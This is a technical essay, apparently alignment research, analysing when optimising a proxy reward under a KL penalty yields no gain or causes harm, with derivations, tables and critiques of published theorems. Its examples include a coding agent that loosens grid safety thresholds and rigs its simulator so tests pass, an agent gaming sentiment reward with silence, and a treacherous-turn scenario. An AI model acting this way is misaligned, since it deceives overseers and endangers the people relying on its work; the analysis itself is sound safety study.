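The paper calls a policy uninformed if it carries no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The standard example is a randomly initialized neural network. The contemporary value is the best expected performance that any uninformed policy can achieve, which the paper treats as the value of the designer's position before anyone deploys an AI. The primordial value is the best expected true performance of an agent that knows its environment and fully optimizes a reward function that is uninformed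 in the same sense. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which can be set anywhere from the contemporary value down to half a standard deviation above the primordial value.

For example, if an untrained network controls a humanoid robot's joints, the robot falls over and stays there. If the robot is instead superintelligent and an untrained network scores its camera images, the robot would do everything in its power to bring about high-scoring images, which might look nothing like today's world.

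Another example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Random actions might cause small disruptions, but even getting a change accepted into the codebase takes considerable skill. A very capable agent might be rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, and the grid is at serious risk of a blackout. Unlike the robot's goal, this agent's goal is related to what the operator wants. The example supports the claim that competence is dangerous when the objective is wrong, even if the objective is far from random.

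Both examples count against equating a capable model's prior with a random state of the world, because random actions rarely produce a random state. A Minecraft player who pressed buttons at random would leave the city almost untouched, since flattening it would take sustained, effective work. Marklund and colleagues put the resulting value only slightly below the baseline.

One exception is Marklund and colleagues' own grid, where every action moves the whole state by up to one cell and nothing counteracts the movement. After about a thousand random steps, the state could be almost anywhere on the grid, so its expected reward would be close to zero, as on an orthogonal course of events. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that random actions may be ruinous in some environments, so they don't use them for either of their reference values. A system with direct control of dangerous machinery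 might be more like the grid than like Minecraft.

Outside such environments, a base policy can be superintelligent without the prior level being catastrophic, because that level depends on what the policy actually does, not on what it could do. A pretrained language model continues text roughly as people would have written it, and developers usually teach it to follow instructions before the optimization that the theorems describe. Such a policy carries a great deal of information about human preferences, unlike a random arrangement of the world or the pursuit of an arbitrary goal.

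The suggestion holds if the base policy is already a competent agent whose goal conflicts with human wishes. Earlier training might have produced such an agent, for example by rewarding success at long tasks without enough regard for how the agent succeeded. A final round of safety training with zero gain would then leave the danger in place. But the catastrophe would come from the base policy, and the theorems would explain only why the safety training failed. Anyone who makes this argument needs separate evidence that the base policy is dangerous.

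*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also contains a model with its own KL penalty. The base policy there is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, so the prior level is the contemporary value, which the paper describes as useless but benign. Under a strong enough penalty, the agent can do better than that even with a proxy that carries very little information about the designer's preferences, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. Without the penalty, a sufficiently capable agent ends in catastrophe under the conditions of the paper's main theorem. The harm in this model comes from moving away from the base policy, so returning to it would be an improvement.

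Marklund and colleagues dropped competent pursuit of an unrelated goal as a reference level in favor of the orthogonal value. How bad such pursuit would be depends on non-obvious facts about the environment, particularly what the agent would achieve. The orthogonal value avoids this problem by describing a course of events directly, without mentioning any agent. But a claim that a particular AI would bring about the orthogonal value then needs a separate argument.

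### What wasted optimization costs

True utility in the theorems is the quality of a model's answers, so it excludes the cost of producing the model. If training uses resources worth C in the same units, zero gain becomes a net loss of C. The commenter on the 2023 post conceded this but still did not think it very bad. The loss can be large for a company, but it cannot exceed what the company spent. Marklund and colleagues' definitions also exclude this cost, because their comparison begins when the agent becomes available, and the money has already been spent whether or not anyone deploys it.

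A project that returns to the starting level can also miss a benefit that a better-run project would have had. In the earlier selection example, a developer who insisted on a score of 1,000 instead of 3 would be no worse off than at the starting level, but would miss almost all of the improvement available from the same reward model.

False assurance can do much more harm. Kwa and colleagues conclude that some policies have very high measured reward and "no actual reward" even at zero KL divergence, though strictly the divergence can be arbitrarily small but not zero. Such a policy looks ideal to a developer who watches the average score and the divergence, because the score has risen sharply while the model has stayed close to a familiar starting point.

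In the Pareto example from the proof of Theorem 1, with a threshold of 100,000, only one answer in 10,000 is wildly overrated. Nearly all the answers are like the base policy's, and someone who read a hundred would have a 99% chance of seeing no overrated ones. If people, rather than the reward model, compared the answers with the base policy's, they would find no improvement. The score alone would not reveal this unless it was so absurdly high, as in the clipped example, that it made the developer suspicious.

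Suppose that not deploying a system is worth 0, deploying its base policy is worth −10, and deploying it after successful safety training is worth 5. The developer knows that the base policy is unsafe and would never release it. The developer trains the model, sees a high score and releases it, but training had zero true gain, so the released model is still worth −10. Training did no harm relative to the base policy, as the theorems allow. But without the misleading score, the developer would not have deployed the model, so the release caused a loss of 10.

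If p is the chance that training had zero gain, the expected value of releasing the system is 5(1 − p) − 10p, which is positive only when p is below one third. A score that would be equally high whether or not training worked gives the developer no reason to revise p. The size of the loss depends on the base policy. If deploying the base policy were worth 3 instead of −10, trusting the score would do little damage, because the developer would be overestimating a model that is still useful.

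The 2023 post also considers using AI to write alignment research, where trust in a score could matter. In its simplified model, people take random 10,000-bit strings as candidate documents and select those that human judges rate highly. The starting level is a meaningless string. If the judges' errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, the top-rated documents are on average no better than random text. A document that no one reads wastes only the effort of finding it. The danger is that people would trust its rating and build a powerful system that they would otherwise have left alone.

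## Errors that favour harmful outcomes

If errors are independent of true utility, no rule that favours higher scores can lower average true utility below the prior level, but if errors depend on true utility, the effect of optimization can range from a large gain to a large loss. A claim of harm therefore needs a premise about which answers the score overrates, and a short calculation shows how strong that premise must be.

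### The covariance condition

Write λ = 1/β for the strength of the tilt, as before, and E_λ for an average under the tilted policy. The average true utility is

E_λ[V] = E₀[V·e^(λU)] / E₀[e^(λU)].

Differentiating this with respect to λ gives E_λ[VU] − E_λ[V]·E_λ[U], which is the covariance of V and U under the tilted policy. Since U = V + X,

dE_λ[V]/dλ = Cov_λ(V, U) = Var_λ(V) + Cov_λ(V, X).

If the proxy correlates positively with true utility in the base policy's output (λ = 0), a little optimization raises true utility. True utility V starts to decline once its covariance with the proxy's error X falls below −Var(V), so a negative covariance alone is not enough. Roughly, the error has to grow by more than one unit for each unit of true utility lost, so that worse answers score higher than better ones.

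When true utility starts to decline, harm follows only later, if at all. The total change in true utility is the slope added up from 0 to λ, so true utility drops below the prior level only when the decline has used up the earlier gain. In Gans's example with three outputs, average quality climbs from 0.743 to about 0.86 at λ = 28, because tilting first takes probability away from the middling output, which has the lowest reward. The worst output then gradually displaces the best one and quality declines, but it does not fall below 0.743 until λ reaches about 121.

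Two special cases help to fix the condition. Under independence Cov(V, X) is zero, so the slope is Var(V) and true utility never declines. If an exactly tilted policy shows any decline at all as the penalty weakens, the errors must depend on true utility. (This inference fails for selection by a threshold, where independent heavy-tailed errors can also cause a decline.)

In the other case, the score U is independent of true utility V. The error U − V then tends to be high for bad answers and low for good ones, and its covariance with V is exactly −Var(V). The slope is zero, and optimization does no harm even though the errors depend very strongly on true utility, because the score favours neither good nor bad answers.

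### Heavy tails, with and without harm

Let X have the Pareto distribution of the clipped example, with a probability of x⁻³ of exceeding x, for x of at least 1. Let V₀ be a standard normal quantity independent of X, and set

V = V₀ − cX and U = V₀ + (1 − c)X.

The error U − V equals X for any c. With c = 0, the error is independent of true utility. With c = 0.1, each unit of error lowers an answer's true utility by a tenth of a unit but still raises its score by nine tenths of a unit.

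The difference would barely show in the base policy's output, where the correlation between proxy reward and true utility is 0.76 with c = 0 and 0.73 with c = 0.1.

Reweighting as in the proof of Theorem 1 can raise the total probability of errors above 10⁶ from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴. The KL divergence is then about 10⁻⁴·(ln 10¹⁴ − 1), or 0.003 nats. These errors average 1.5 million, so the overall average error rises by 150. Average true utility does not change if c = 0, but if c = 0.1 it falls by 15, about 15 times its standard deviation under the base policy, while average proxy reward rises by 135.

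Corollary 1 is true in both cases, but it gives only an upper bound. With c = 0.1, V has a heavy lower tail, and policies that favour disastrous answers gain reward because the error is larger than the damage.

One might object that nothing forces training to find that particular policy. Clipping X at 10⁶ gives the objective an exact optimum and removes the objection. The covariance condition becomes very simple in this case, because the slope works out as

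Cov_λ(V, U) = 1 − c(1 − c)·Var_λ(X).

With c = 0.1, true utility declines once the variance of the error exceeds 11.1. The variance is 0.75 under the base policy, and tilting increases it.

| Tilt strength λ | Change in true utility, c = 0 | Change in true utility, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10/10⁶ | +0.00001 | +0.000009 |
| 20/10⁶ | +0.00002 | +0.00001 |
| 30/10⁶ | +0.00003 | −0.06 |
| 40/10⁶ | +0.00004 | −470 |
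| 50/10⁶ | +0.00005 | −97,000 |

With c = 0.1, true utility peaks at a tilt strength of about 18/10⁶ and falls back to the prior level by 21/10⁶. At 40/10⁶ the divergence is only 0.16 nats. The two columns have the same distribution of errors, including the tail, so the tail cannot determine whether the result is no gain or disaster. It does, however, make the disaster large and reachable at low divergence.

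### Harm with light tails

Errors can also do harm without a heavy tail. Suppose an answer's true value V is standard normal, and the score's error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −2 and −1, and is 0 otherwise. The score is then exactly right for most answers, but noisy, though unbiased, for the fairly bad answers in that range, which make up about 14% of the total.

Under the base policy, this proxy looks better than either version of the last one. Its error has zero covariance with true utility, and the correlation between U and V is 0.80. That changes under tilting, which keeps the overrated members of the band and discards the underrated ones.

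| λ | Average true utility | Var(V) | Cov(V, X) | Slope | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.45 | −1.13 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 2 | −0.60 | 1.96 | −4.22 | −2.26 | 8.0 |
| 3 | −1.21 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 20 |

True utility peaks at about 0.75 near λ = 1.15, and harm begins near λ = 1.76. By λ = 3 almost all the probability is in the band. Tilting still gives more weight to the better answers within it, so true utility then rises slowly towards −1, the band's upper edge. If the same errors were assigned to answers at random, average true utility would be exactly λ. At λ = 3 that would be 3, compared with −1.21 in the table.

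The mechanism is easiest to see in the multipliers. Averaging e^(λX) over a normal error with variance σ² gives e^(λ²σ²/2), so tilting multiplies the weight of answers with true utility v by

exp( λv + λ²σ²(v)/2 ),

where σ²(v) is the variance of the error at that level. At λ = 1, the multiplier is 20 for an answer worth 3 and 1.6 for an answer worth −1.5. At λ = 3, it is about 8,100 for the good answer and 730,000 for the bad one. True utility enters through λ and the variance of the error through λ², so as long as σ² has an upper limit and errors are normal, strong tilting ends up wherever the errors vary most. An evaluator that is unbiased at every level of quality gives no protection against this.

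Together, the two examples show that heavy tails are neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. The second is also a counterexample to Theorem 4, because the theorem's formal statement does not assume independence.

Kwa and colleagues use a similar example in a footnote to show that light-tailed, unbiased errors do not guarantee success without independence. In their example, the noisy band runs from −1 to 1, and they select answers that score at least t instead of tilting. They give the limit of average true utility as 0, but direct calculation gives 1.

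For large t, nearly every answer that passes comes from the noisy band, because an error of about t with standard deviation 2 is far more likely than a true utility of t with standard deviation 1. Within the band, an answer worth v needs an error of at least t − v to pass, and the chance of such an error is roughly proportional to e^(−(t−v)²/8). Expanding the square gives a factor of e^(tv/4), which increases with v, and more steeply as t grows. The answers that pass are therefore concentrated near the band's upper edge.

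| Score threshold t | Average true utility of answers that pass |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

The footnote's main point still holds after the correction, because true utility stays finite, whereas with independent errors of the same size it would have grown without limit. But the example shows a modest gain rather than zero gain. The band would have to end at 0 to produce zero gain, and below 0 to produce harm.

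Reducing a reward model's errors on the best answers alone can make strong optimization worse. If the errors start out independent with variance 4, making the score perfectly accurate for every answer outside the band produces the footnote's example, and the gain falls from unlimited to at most 1. The very good answers had scored highest partly because they were overestimated. Once the score rates them correctly, overrated mediocre answers score higher.

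### How bad it can get

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to Thomas's 2023 post, constructs an unbiased evaluator under which selection drives true utility V to minus infinity. The evaluator is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate a very bad answer by the same large amount, and this amount grows quickly as answers get worse. The construction works for any distribution of V with a finite mean and no lower limit.

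In a simple numerical example, true utility V is standard normal, and the error X is V² or −V² with equal probability when V is negative and 0 otherwise. An answer worth −3 then scores either 6 or −12. Average true utility is 0.79 among answers that score at least 2, −3.3 among those that score at least 6, and −4.2 among those that score at least 12. An answer with no error needs a true utility of 12 to score 12, but an answer worth −4 scores 12 half the time. The errors in this example are also light-tailed.

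A harder exercise in the appendix is to get the same result while also limiting the variance of the error at every level of true utility. Theorem 6 of *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang, gives a solution. In it, true utility V is never positive, and −V has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The error has mean zero and the same small variance ε² at every level of V, but the shape of its tail changes. The density of the error falls off as a power of its size, with exponent 4 + 1/(1 − V), which is 5 for the best answers and approaches 4 for the worst. As the score threshold rises, average true utility goes to minus infinity.

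This theorem is unsettling because the measure looks so good beforehand. Its correlation with true utility is 1/√(1 + ε²), which is 0.995 for ε = 0.1 and approaches 1 as ε shrinks. Neither a high correlation nor unbiased errors of uniform variance rules out unlimited harm.

In this model, the average true utility falls very slowly as the selection threshold rises. Among answers that score above a high threshold t, the weight on a true utility of −h is roughly proportional to exp(−h − ln(t)/(1 + h)). This weight peaks at h = √(ln t) − 1, so the average falls only about as fast as √(ln t) grows. Bringing it down to −10 would take a threshold on the order of 10⁴⁵ times the typical error. The theorem shows that a certain kind of guarantee cannot exist, but it gives little reason to expect large harm from any feasible amount of selection in this model. The versions with c = 0.1 and with the noisy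 band produce harm with far less selection.

### What "weak" and "strong" mean

Most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results assume independence, and there their terms can mislead. They call a case weak if the correlation between measure and goal among the highest-scoring answers is near zero, and strong if it is negative. Their abstract describes over-optimization as "useless" in the weak case and "harmful" in the strong case. However, a negative correlation among the top answers, much like the slope in the covariance condition, indicates the direction in which further optimization moves the goal. It does not show whether the goal has fallen below where it started.

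In the weak case, true utility V is uniform between 0 and 1, and the error is independent and exponential with mean μ. For any threshold above 1, an answer with true utility v passes with probability proportional to e^(v/μ). This factor does not depend on the threshold, so raising the threshold further does not change the average true utility of the answers that pass. If the mean error is 0.01, that average levels off at 0.99, compared with 0.5 under the prior. More optimization would not help at that point, but average true utility is already close to its maximum of 1.

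In the strong case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead give the error a power-law tail. If the error exceeds x with probability (0.01/x)^2.5 for x of at least 0.01, answers that score above 1 have an average true utility of 0.99. The average falls to 0.64 for scores above 2 and 0.52 for scores above 11. This steep decline ends at the prior level of 0.5, as they note.

The correlation turns negative because, when a power-law error exceeds a given size, the expected overshoot is proportional to that size. A bad answer needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, so it tends to pass by more when it does. Among the answers that pass, the worst therefore have somewhat higher scores.

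El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a possible source of harmful dependence. In a small simulation, a recommender system proposes content to a user whose preferences drift towards whatever they have already consumed. The measure used to choose the algorithm's setting uses the wrong value for the user's susceptibility to this drift. Measure and goal correlate at 0.8 over 100,000 settings, yet the setting that scores best on the measure has a goal value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best available. The same feedback between user and algorithm shapes both the goal and the error in the measure, so the error isn't random noise. The 98% shortfall is a large loss of opportunity, but whether it is also harm depends on how 986 compares with the average over all the settings, which is the prior level in this case.

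Their other suggestion is more speculative, as they say. Suppose that the score has no long tail but true utility has a long lower tail, because a few outcomes are disasters. The error, which is the score minus the true utility, would then be heavy-tailed, with its largest values at the disasters. This isn't sufficient for harm, though, because optimization favours disasters only if they score better than ordinary outcomes. If the evaluator fails to notice disasters and gives them average scores, optimization wouldn't favour them.

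### Dropping independence

Majka and El-Mhamdi set out to remove the independence assumption and work through two cases. In the first, V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. Among answers that score above a high threshold t, average true utility is approximately

t·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The numerator, a + c, is the slope from the covariance condition. Tilting a joint normal distribution moves its mean but doesn't change its variances or covariances, so the slope stays constant. Average true utility is therefore the prior level plus λ(a + c), and a normal proxy that helps at first keeps helping. Harm requires c to be below −a. Since a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations in magnitude, b must also be larger than a. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, proxy and true utility have a correlation of −0.35 before any optimization, which a developer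 could discover from an ordinary sample.

A mildly negative covariance can look like an advantage. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, answers above a high threshold t have an average true utility of 0.8t when the covariance c is 0, and about t when c = −0.25. A negative covariance means that errors tend to be low where quality is high, so a high score takes more quality to reach.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that when both quantities have light tails, dependence does not change the nature of the effect, and they list this combination as benign in their summary table. Their proof covers only joint normality. In the example with the noisy band, the tails are light throughout and the correlation is positive at the start, but the limit is harmful, so the conclusion does not extend to light tails in general.

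The second case does produce harm. True utility V is exponential with mean 1, and the error has a power-law tail. The error is η·Y^(1/(b−1)), where Y is 1 plus an exponential variable with rate V, and b now stands for the exponent of the error's density. Lower values of V make large values of Y, and therefore large errors, more likely. For large t, the average true utility among answers scoring above t is approximately (η/t)^(b−1), which goes to zero, the lowest value V can take.

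Setting η = 1 and b = 4 gives the error the same x⁻³ tail as before. The correlation between proxy and true utility under the base policy is 0.65. Exact calculation gives the following averages.

| Score threshold | Share of answers that pass | Average true utility of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 2.8% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 1.1 |
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.012% | 0.001 |

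Selecting the top 3% of answers more than triples true utility. Harm begins only when about one answer in a thousand passes the threshold, and it then sets in quickly. At a threshold of 5, the limiting formula gives an average true utility of 0.008 instead of the correct 3.5, because it leaves out the answers that pass by being very good. Those answers become too rare to matter only at higher thresholds.

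Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what happens under independence. This is correct if optimization is measured by the score threshold. But in this model the share of answers that pass the threshold is also approximately (η/t)^(b−1), so at high thresholds average true utility is about equal to that share, for any b. Two developers who both keep the highest-scoring hundred-thousandth of their answers would therefore get about the same true utility, whichever tail their errors had.

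Their labels do not track harm either, since "strong" applies only to a goal that falls to its minimum. In the example with the noisy band, true utility ends one standard deviation below the prior level, which is harmful, but the case counts as weak because V has no minimum to reach. Conversely, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong case involves no harm.

### Is independence plausible?

Critics of the 2023 post focused on its independence assumption from the start. One reviewer, in a comment on Thomas's post, praised the use of actual mathematics but found the assumption implausible. The reviewer argued that the usual reason to worry about Goodhart's law is that a proxy behaves differently in different domains. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but they would not in a world with many more lifeless replicas of people than actual people. Likewise, an expert judge forms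 a sound opinion of an ordinary research proposal, but not of one that contains "superhumanly clever manipulation". The reviewer did not expect such effects to behave like random noise. These are cases of what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart.

The reviewer also noted that independence is always relative to some distribution over possible solutions, and that the post does not discuss what this distribution means. For a language model, the distribution would be the base policy. Errors could be unrelated to quality in a sample of ordinary answers, but that would be almost no evidence about the rare answers that strong optimization will favour, as the example with c = 0.1 illustrates.

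In the smile example, the score is uninformative about quality within the world of replicas, so by the covariance condition, further optimization there would do neither good nor harm. The harm comes from reaching that world, which has more smiles and fewer happy people than the ordinary one. The objection therefore contains two claims. The first is that the proxy stops tracking quality somewhere, which breaks independence. The second, which alone implies harm, is that the places where it stops are both bad and highly rated.

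The authors largely accepted the criticism, and Thomas had already conceded in the post that V and X "will not be independent", though for a different reason than the reviewer's. More complicated or more heavily optimized plans probably have larger effects on the world, so their true utility varies more. They are also harder to evaluate, so their errors vary more. The post adds that very good plans may sometimes be easier to evaluate, as with formal proofs, which a computer can check.

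Neither consideration settles whether true utility rises or falls. Suppose 99% of plans are ordinary, with an average true utility of 0, and 1% are ambitious, with an average of −5, so the prior average is −0.05. Suppose also that only the ambitious plans have heavy-tailed errors, and that within each group errors are independent of true utility, which is light-tailed. Selecting for very high scores then leaves only ambitious plans, and Theorem 5, applied within that group, implies that their average true utility approaches −5. If the ambitious plans had averaged +5, the same selection would have ended at +5. Independence fails across the full set of plans in both versions, and the outcome depends on how good the hard-to-judge plans are on average. Accurate evaluation of the best plans is not a safeguard by itself, since it is the reason the footnote's example loses most of its gain.

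One of the authors defended independence as a starting point. Some properties of a plan, such as a real solution to a technical problem, raise its rating and make it better, while others, such as sophisticated words or an optimistic tone, raise its rating without improving it. The author thought it reasonable for a toy model to treat the two kinds as separate and additive, and expected similar results to hold under much weaker assumptions. Kwa and colleagues later reported that the intuitively obvious ways of weakening independence make the favourable results false, and gave the footnote's example as evidence.

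*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024) drops the independence assumption, which it describes as the weakest part of its authors' earlier work. As a result, Corollary 1 reaches only a weaker, one-sided conclusion.

Kwa and colleagues also use dependence to explain why earlier experiments found that true utility declines under strong optimization. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, and their theorems seem to rule out a decline when errors are light-tailed and independent. They suggest that policies optimized for high error may trigger features of the reward model that go with low true utility. They allow for other explanations, including heavy tails that their search missed or that only the other laboratory's reward models had. Those alternatives could not explain a decline under an exactly tilted policy, where independent errors never cause one, but they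 remain possible because real training only approximates tilting.

In a later forum exchange, one author said that, because errors are not independent, expected utility would depend mostly on how good the outcomes with extremely high error are. They doubted that an outcome whose value people had overestimated by ten trillion points would be especially good. That doubt is a judgement about the world and can't be derived from a theorem about tails.

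## How much harm a small divergence allows

The KL penalty might keep the damage small even if nobody can tell in advance which answers will get too high a score. That depends on how bad the base policy's rarest answers are.

### A limit that holds for any proxy

Let H be the amount by which an answer's true utility falls short of the prior level, so that H averages zero under the base policy. The identity that limits gains in Theorem 2 limits losses too. For every t above 0,

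E_π[H] ≤ ( KL(π‖π₀) + ln E₀[e^(tH)] ) / t.

The proxy reward doesn't appear in this formula, so the limit applies to training on any score, even one designed to do damage. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives two-sided bounds of this kind for rewards and notes that no algorithm can beat them.

If the tails of H are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best choice of t limits harm to σ√(2·KL). This limit is 0.14σ at 0.01 nats and 4.5σ at 10 nats. If the tails are like those of an exponential distribution, the limit has an added term proportional to the divergence, which raises it to about 14.5σ at 10 nats.

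Both limits shrink to zero as the divergence does. So if harm is light-tailed under the base policy, optimization that produces no true gain in the limit also causes no added harm, regardless of how the errors depend on true utility. A developer who cannot assume that the two are independent could instead rely on true utility having a light lower tail.

If harm is heavy-tailed, the average of e^(tH) is infinite for every positive t, so the bound places no limit on harm. A better proof wouldn't provide one, because Theorem 1 then applies to harm itself. In the earlier example with c = 0.1, a divergence of 0.003 nats was enough to lose 15 units.

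Ordinary testing is a poor way to tell which case applies. Ten thousand sampled answers provide almost no information about outcomes that the base policy produces once in a trillion, but one such outcome can dominate the average of e^(tH) if it is harmful enough.

### Does harm have a floor?

Suppose the best and worst possible outcomes are L units apart. Average true utility can then change by at most L times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most √(KL/2), so

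harm ≤ L·√(KL/2).

This is a tenth of L at 0.02 nats. At 2 nats it reaches L and no longer rules anything out.

Results in which true utility goes to minus infinity, such as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 6, therefore require a utility scale with no lower bound. It isn't obvious that the outcomes people fear most belong on such a scale.

Extinction is a single outcome, and on most views its badness is the value of whatever would otherwise have happened, which is finite if the future's value is. A language model usually gives every token a nonzero probability, so any text is possible, although *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. If extinction were infinitely bad and even one possible text could lead to it, the prior level would already be minus infinity, and nobody could measure gain or harm against it.

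The scale of harm is more plausibly unlimited for lasting suffering, because more victims or more years always make it worse. Finite resources still set a floor in practice, and so does discounting, if the harm at each moment has a limit. If equal additions of suffering always count equally, and there is no limit to how much could be added, then for any certain loss and any tiny probability, some outcome is so bad that even that small a chance of it would be worse. If the scale has a floor, a tenfold increase in victims hardly matters close to that floor. Many people would reject both conclusions.

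The forum post *when to use quantilization* calls a limit on losses unrealistic for AI systems in general, since their actions could do astronomical harm. Such harm would still be finite, but the size of the worst possible loss matters more than whether a limit exists. If ordinary answers differ by about one unit and the worst outcome is 10¹² units lower, Pinsker's inequality still allows an expected loss of about 700 million units at a KL divergence of a millionth of a nat.

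### Rare disasters

Pinsker's inequality ignores how unlikely the bad outcome was at the start. Suppose the base policy causes some disaster with probability p, and the new policy causes it with probability q. The smallest divergence that allows this is

q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

| Probability of disaster after training | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻¹² | p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 nats | 0.02 nats | 0.22 nats |
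| 1% | 0.08 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.4 | 23 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 13 | 114 |
| Near certainty | 14 | 28 | 230 |

Rarity protects only through its logarithm. Going from one in a million to one in a trillion roughly doubles the price. The variational bound shows the same thing if H is replaced by a quantity that equals 1 in a disaster and 0 otherwise. Setting t = ln(1/p) gives

q ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p),

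which is 39% for a one-in-a-trillion disaster at 10 nats.

Training produces these divergences only if the gain in score outweighs the penalty. Suppose the disaster scores Δ points more than every other answer, and the others all score the same. Tilting then multiplies the odds of disaster by e^(Δ/β). If the disaster starts at one in a trillion, its probability reaches 1% when Δ is about 23β, 50% at 28β and 99% at 32β. If it scores no higher than the rest, tilting doesn't make it any likelier. The penalty can therefore leave room for a catastrophe, but the no-gain theorems don't imply that one will occur.

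Some outputs are so improbable under the reference model that producing them even occasionally requires a large KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly, and the best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. Producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise average reward by only about 0.02. But a disaster can usually be brought about by many different texts, and its probability is the sum of theirs, which can be far larger than the probability of any one of them.

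The figures so far are for a single answer, but a deployed model gives many. If a disaster has a one-in-a-trillion chance per answer, the chance that it happens at least once in a billion answers is 0.1%. Raising its probability to one in a billion per answer makes that chance 63% and requires a KL divergence of about six billionths of a nat per answer.

### How far training moves a model

Published figures for whole answers are less common than figures for β. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give some in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, from an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation while the original model played the student. The agent earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and its policy could diverge from the original by at most 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode.

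With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, so a long run of silence earned a lot of reward. Most of the divergence came early, as the agent established the pattern, and continuing it added little. The 10-nat agents stayed silent less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's transcripts to the 20-nat agents' in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agents' in 85%. If the judge was right, this is a mild harm in the sense used here. A divergence of 10 nats would also be enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-trillion disaster to 39%, and 20 nats would be enough to raise it to 74%.

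Cohen and colleagues also note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The agent was therefore probably more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of a model trained to imitate it. An imitator gives some probability to things that people would never do, and an optimizer can raise that probability. In the table above, p is the model's probability of disaster, which may be much higher than a person's.

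They prove a stronger version for an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis. After a simple, unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward at a modest divergence, however much human data the predictor has learned from. They argue that earning that much reward would often require dangerous behaviour. They concede that the predictor is unrealistic and that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

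Selecting the best of n sampled answers moves a policy less. Mroueh proves that, under mild conditions, the resulting policy's KL divergence from the original is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for the best of a thousand.

Many training runs have no such limit. *DAPO* (2025) drops the KL penalty because models trained to reason at length move far from their starting point anyway. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the penalty may be unnecessary where a program can check the answers. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training collapsed without a penalty when rewards were sparse, but its penalty measured movement from a recent snapshot of the policy, so it stabilized training without limiting how far the policy moved overall.

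The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the formula. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that one common implementation adds only random noise that averages to zero. Another in effect penalizes KL(π₀‖π), with the two policies swapped, at least when the model makes a single choice. The swapped version gives almost no protection against rare disasters. Raising a disaster's probability to 1% produces a divergence of about 0.01 nats, and raising it to 50% produces 0.69, whether it began at one in a million or one in a trillion. The bounds in this section require the actual divergence, which a developer can't infer from β.

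### Would anyone notice?

A researcher who helped prove the no-gain theorems initially wrote that an observer who saw only actions might be unable to tell a policy like those in the proofs from the base policy. A commenter objected that training would have to sample some of the rare, extremely high-scoring answers to learn them, and that scores high enough to change the policy despite this rarity should be trivial to catch as outliers. The one exception the commenter could think of, which they considered much more speculative, was that a model that had learned to pursue reward itself might work out how the reward function behaves and produce an extreme answer it had never tried.

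The author accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". They worried mainly about future training methods that optimize better and are harder to inspect, such as one in which an agent simulates situations internally and learns from them without producing any output. They had no particular sense that the field was heading that way.

The commenter's argument is strongest in the heavy-tailed case, where a score of 100,000 among scores near 1 is hard to miss. It is weaker when scores have a modest maximum. At β = 0.1, a disastrous answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance becomes as likely as not with a score advantage of only 2.8 points, which could lie within the ordinary spread of scores. Training would still have to find such an answer, but its score wouldn't look unusual.

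Sampling the finished model helps detect a failure only if the failure is common enough. If one answer in ten thousand fails, testers need to sample about 46,000 answers for a 99% chance of seeing a failure, and they have to recognize it on sight.

The paper also distinguishes these failures from a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it can successfully act against its developers. An AI planning a coup would know its situation and choose its moment to maximize the chance of success. The policies in the theorems do neither. They produce extreme answers at a rate that keeps reward high and divergence low, which is unrelated to the best rate for seizing power. Testing is therefore more informative, because such a policy doesn't behave better when someone is watching.

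### Capping the multiplier

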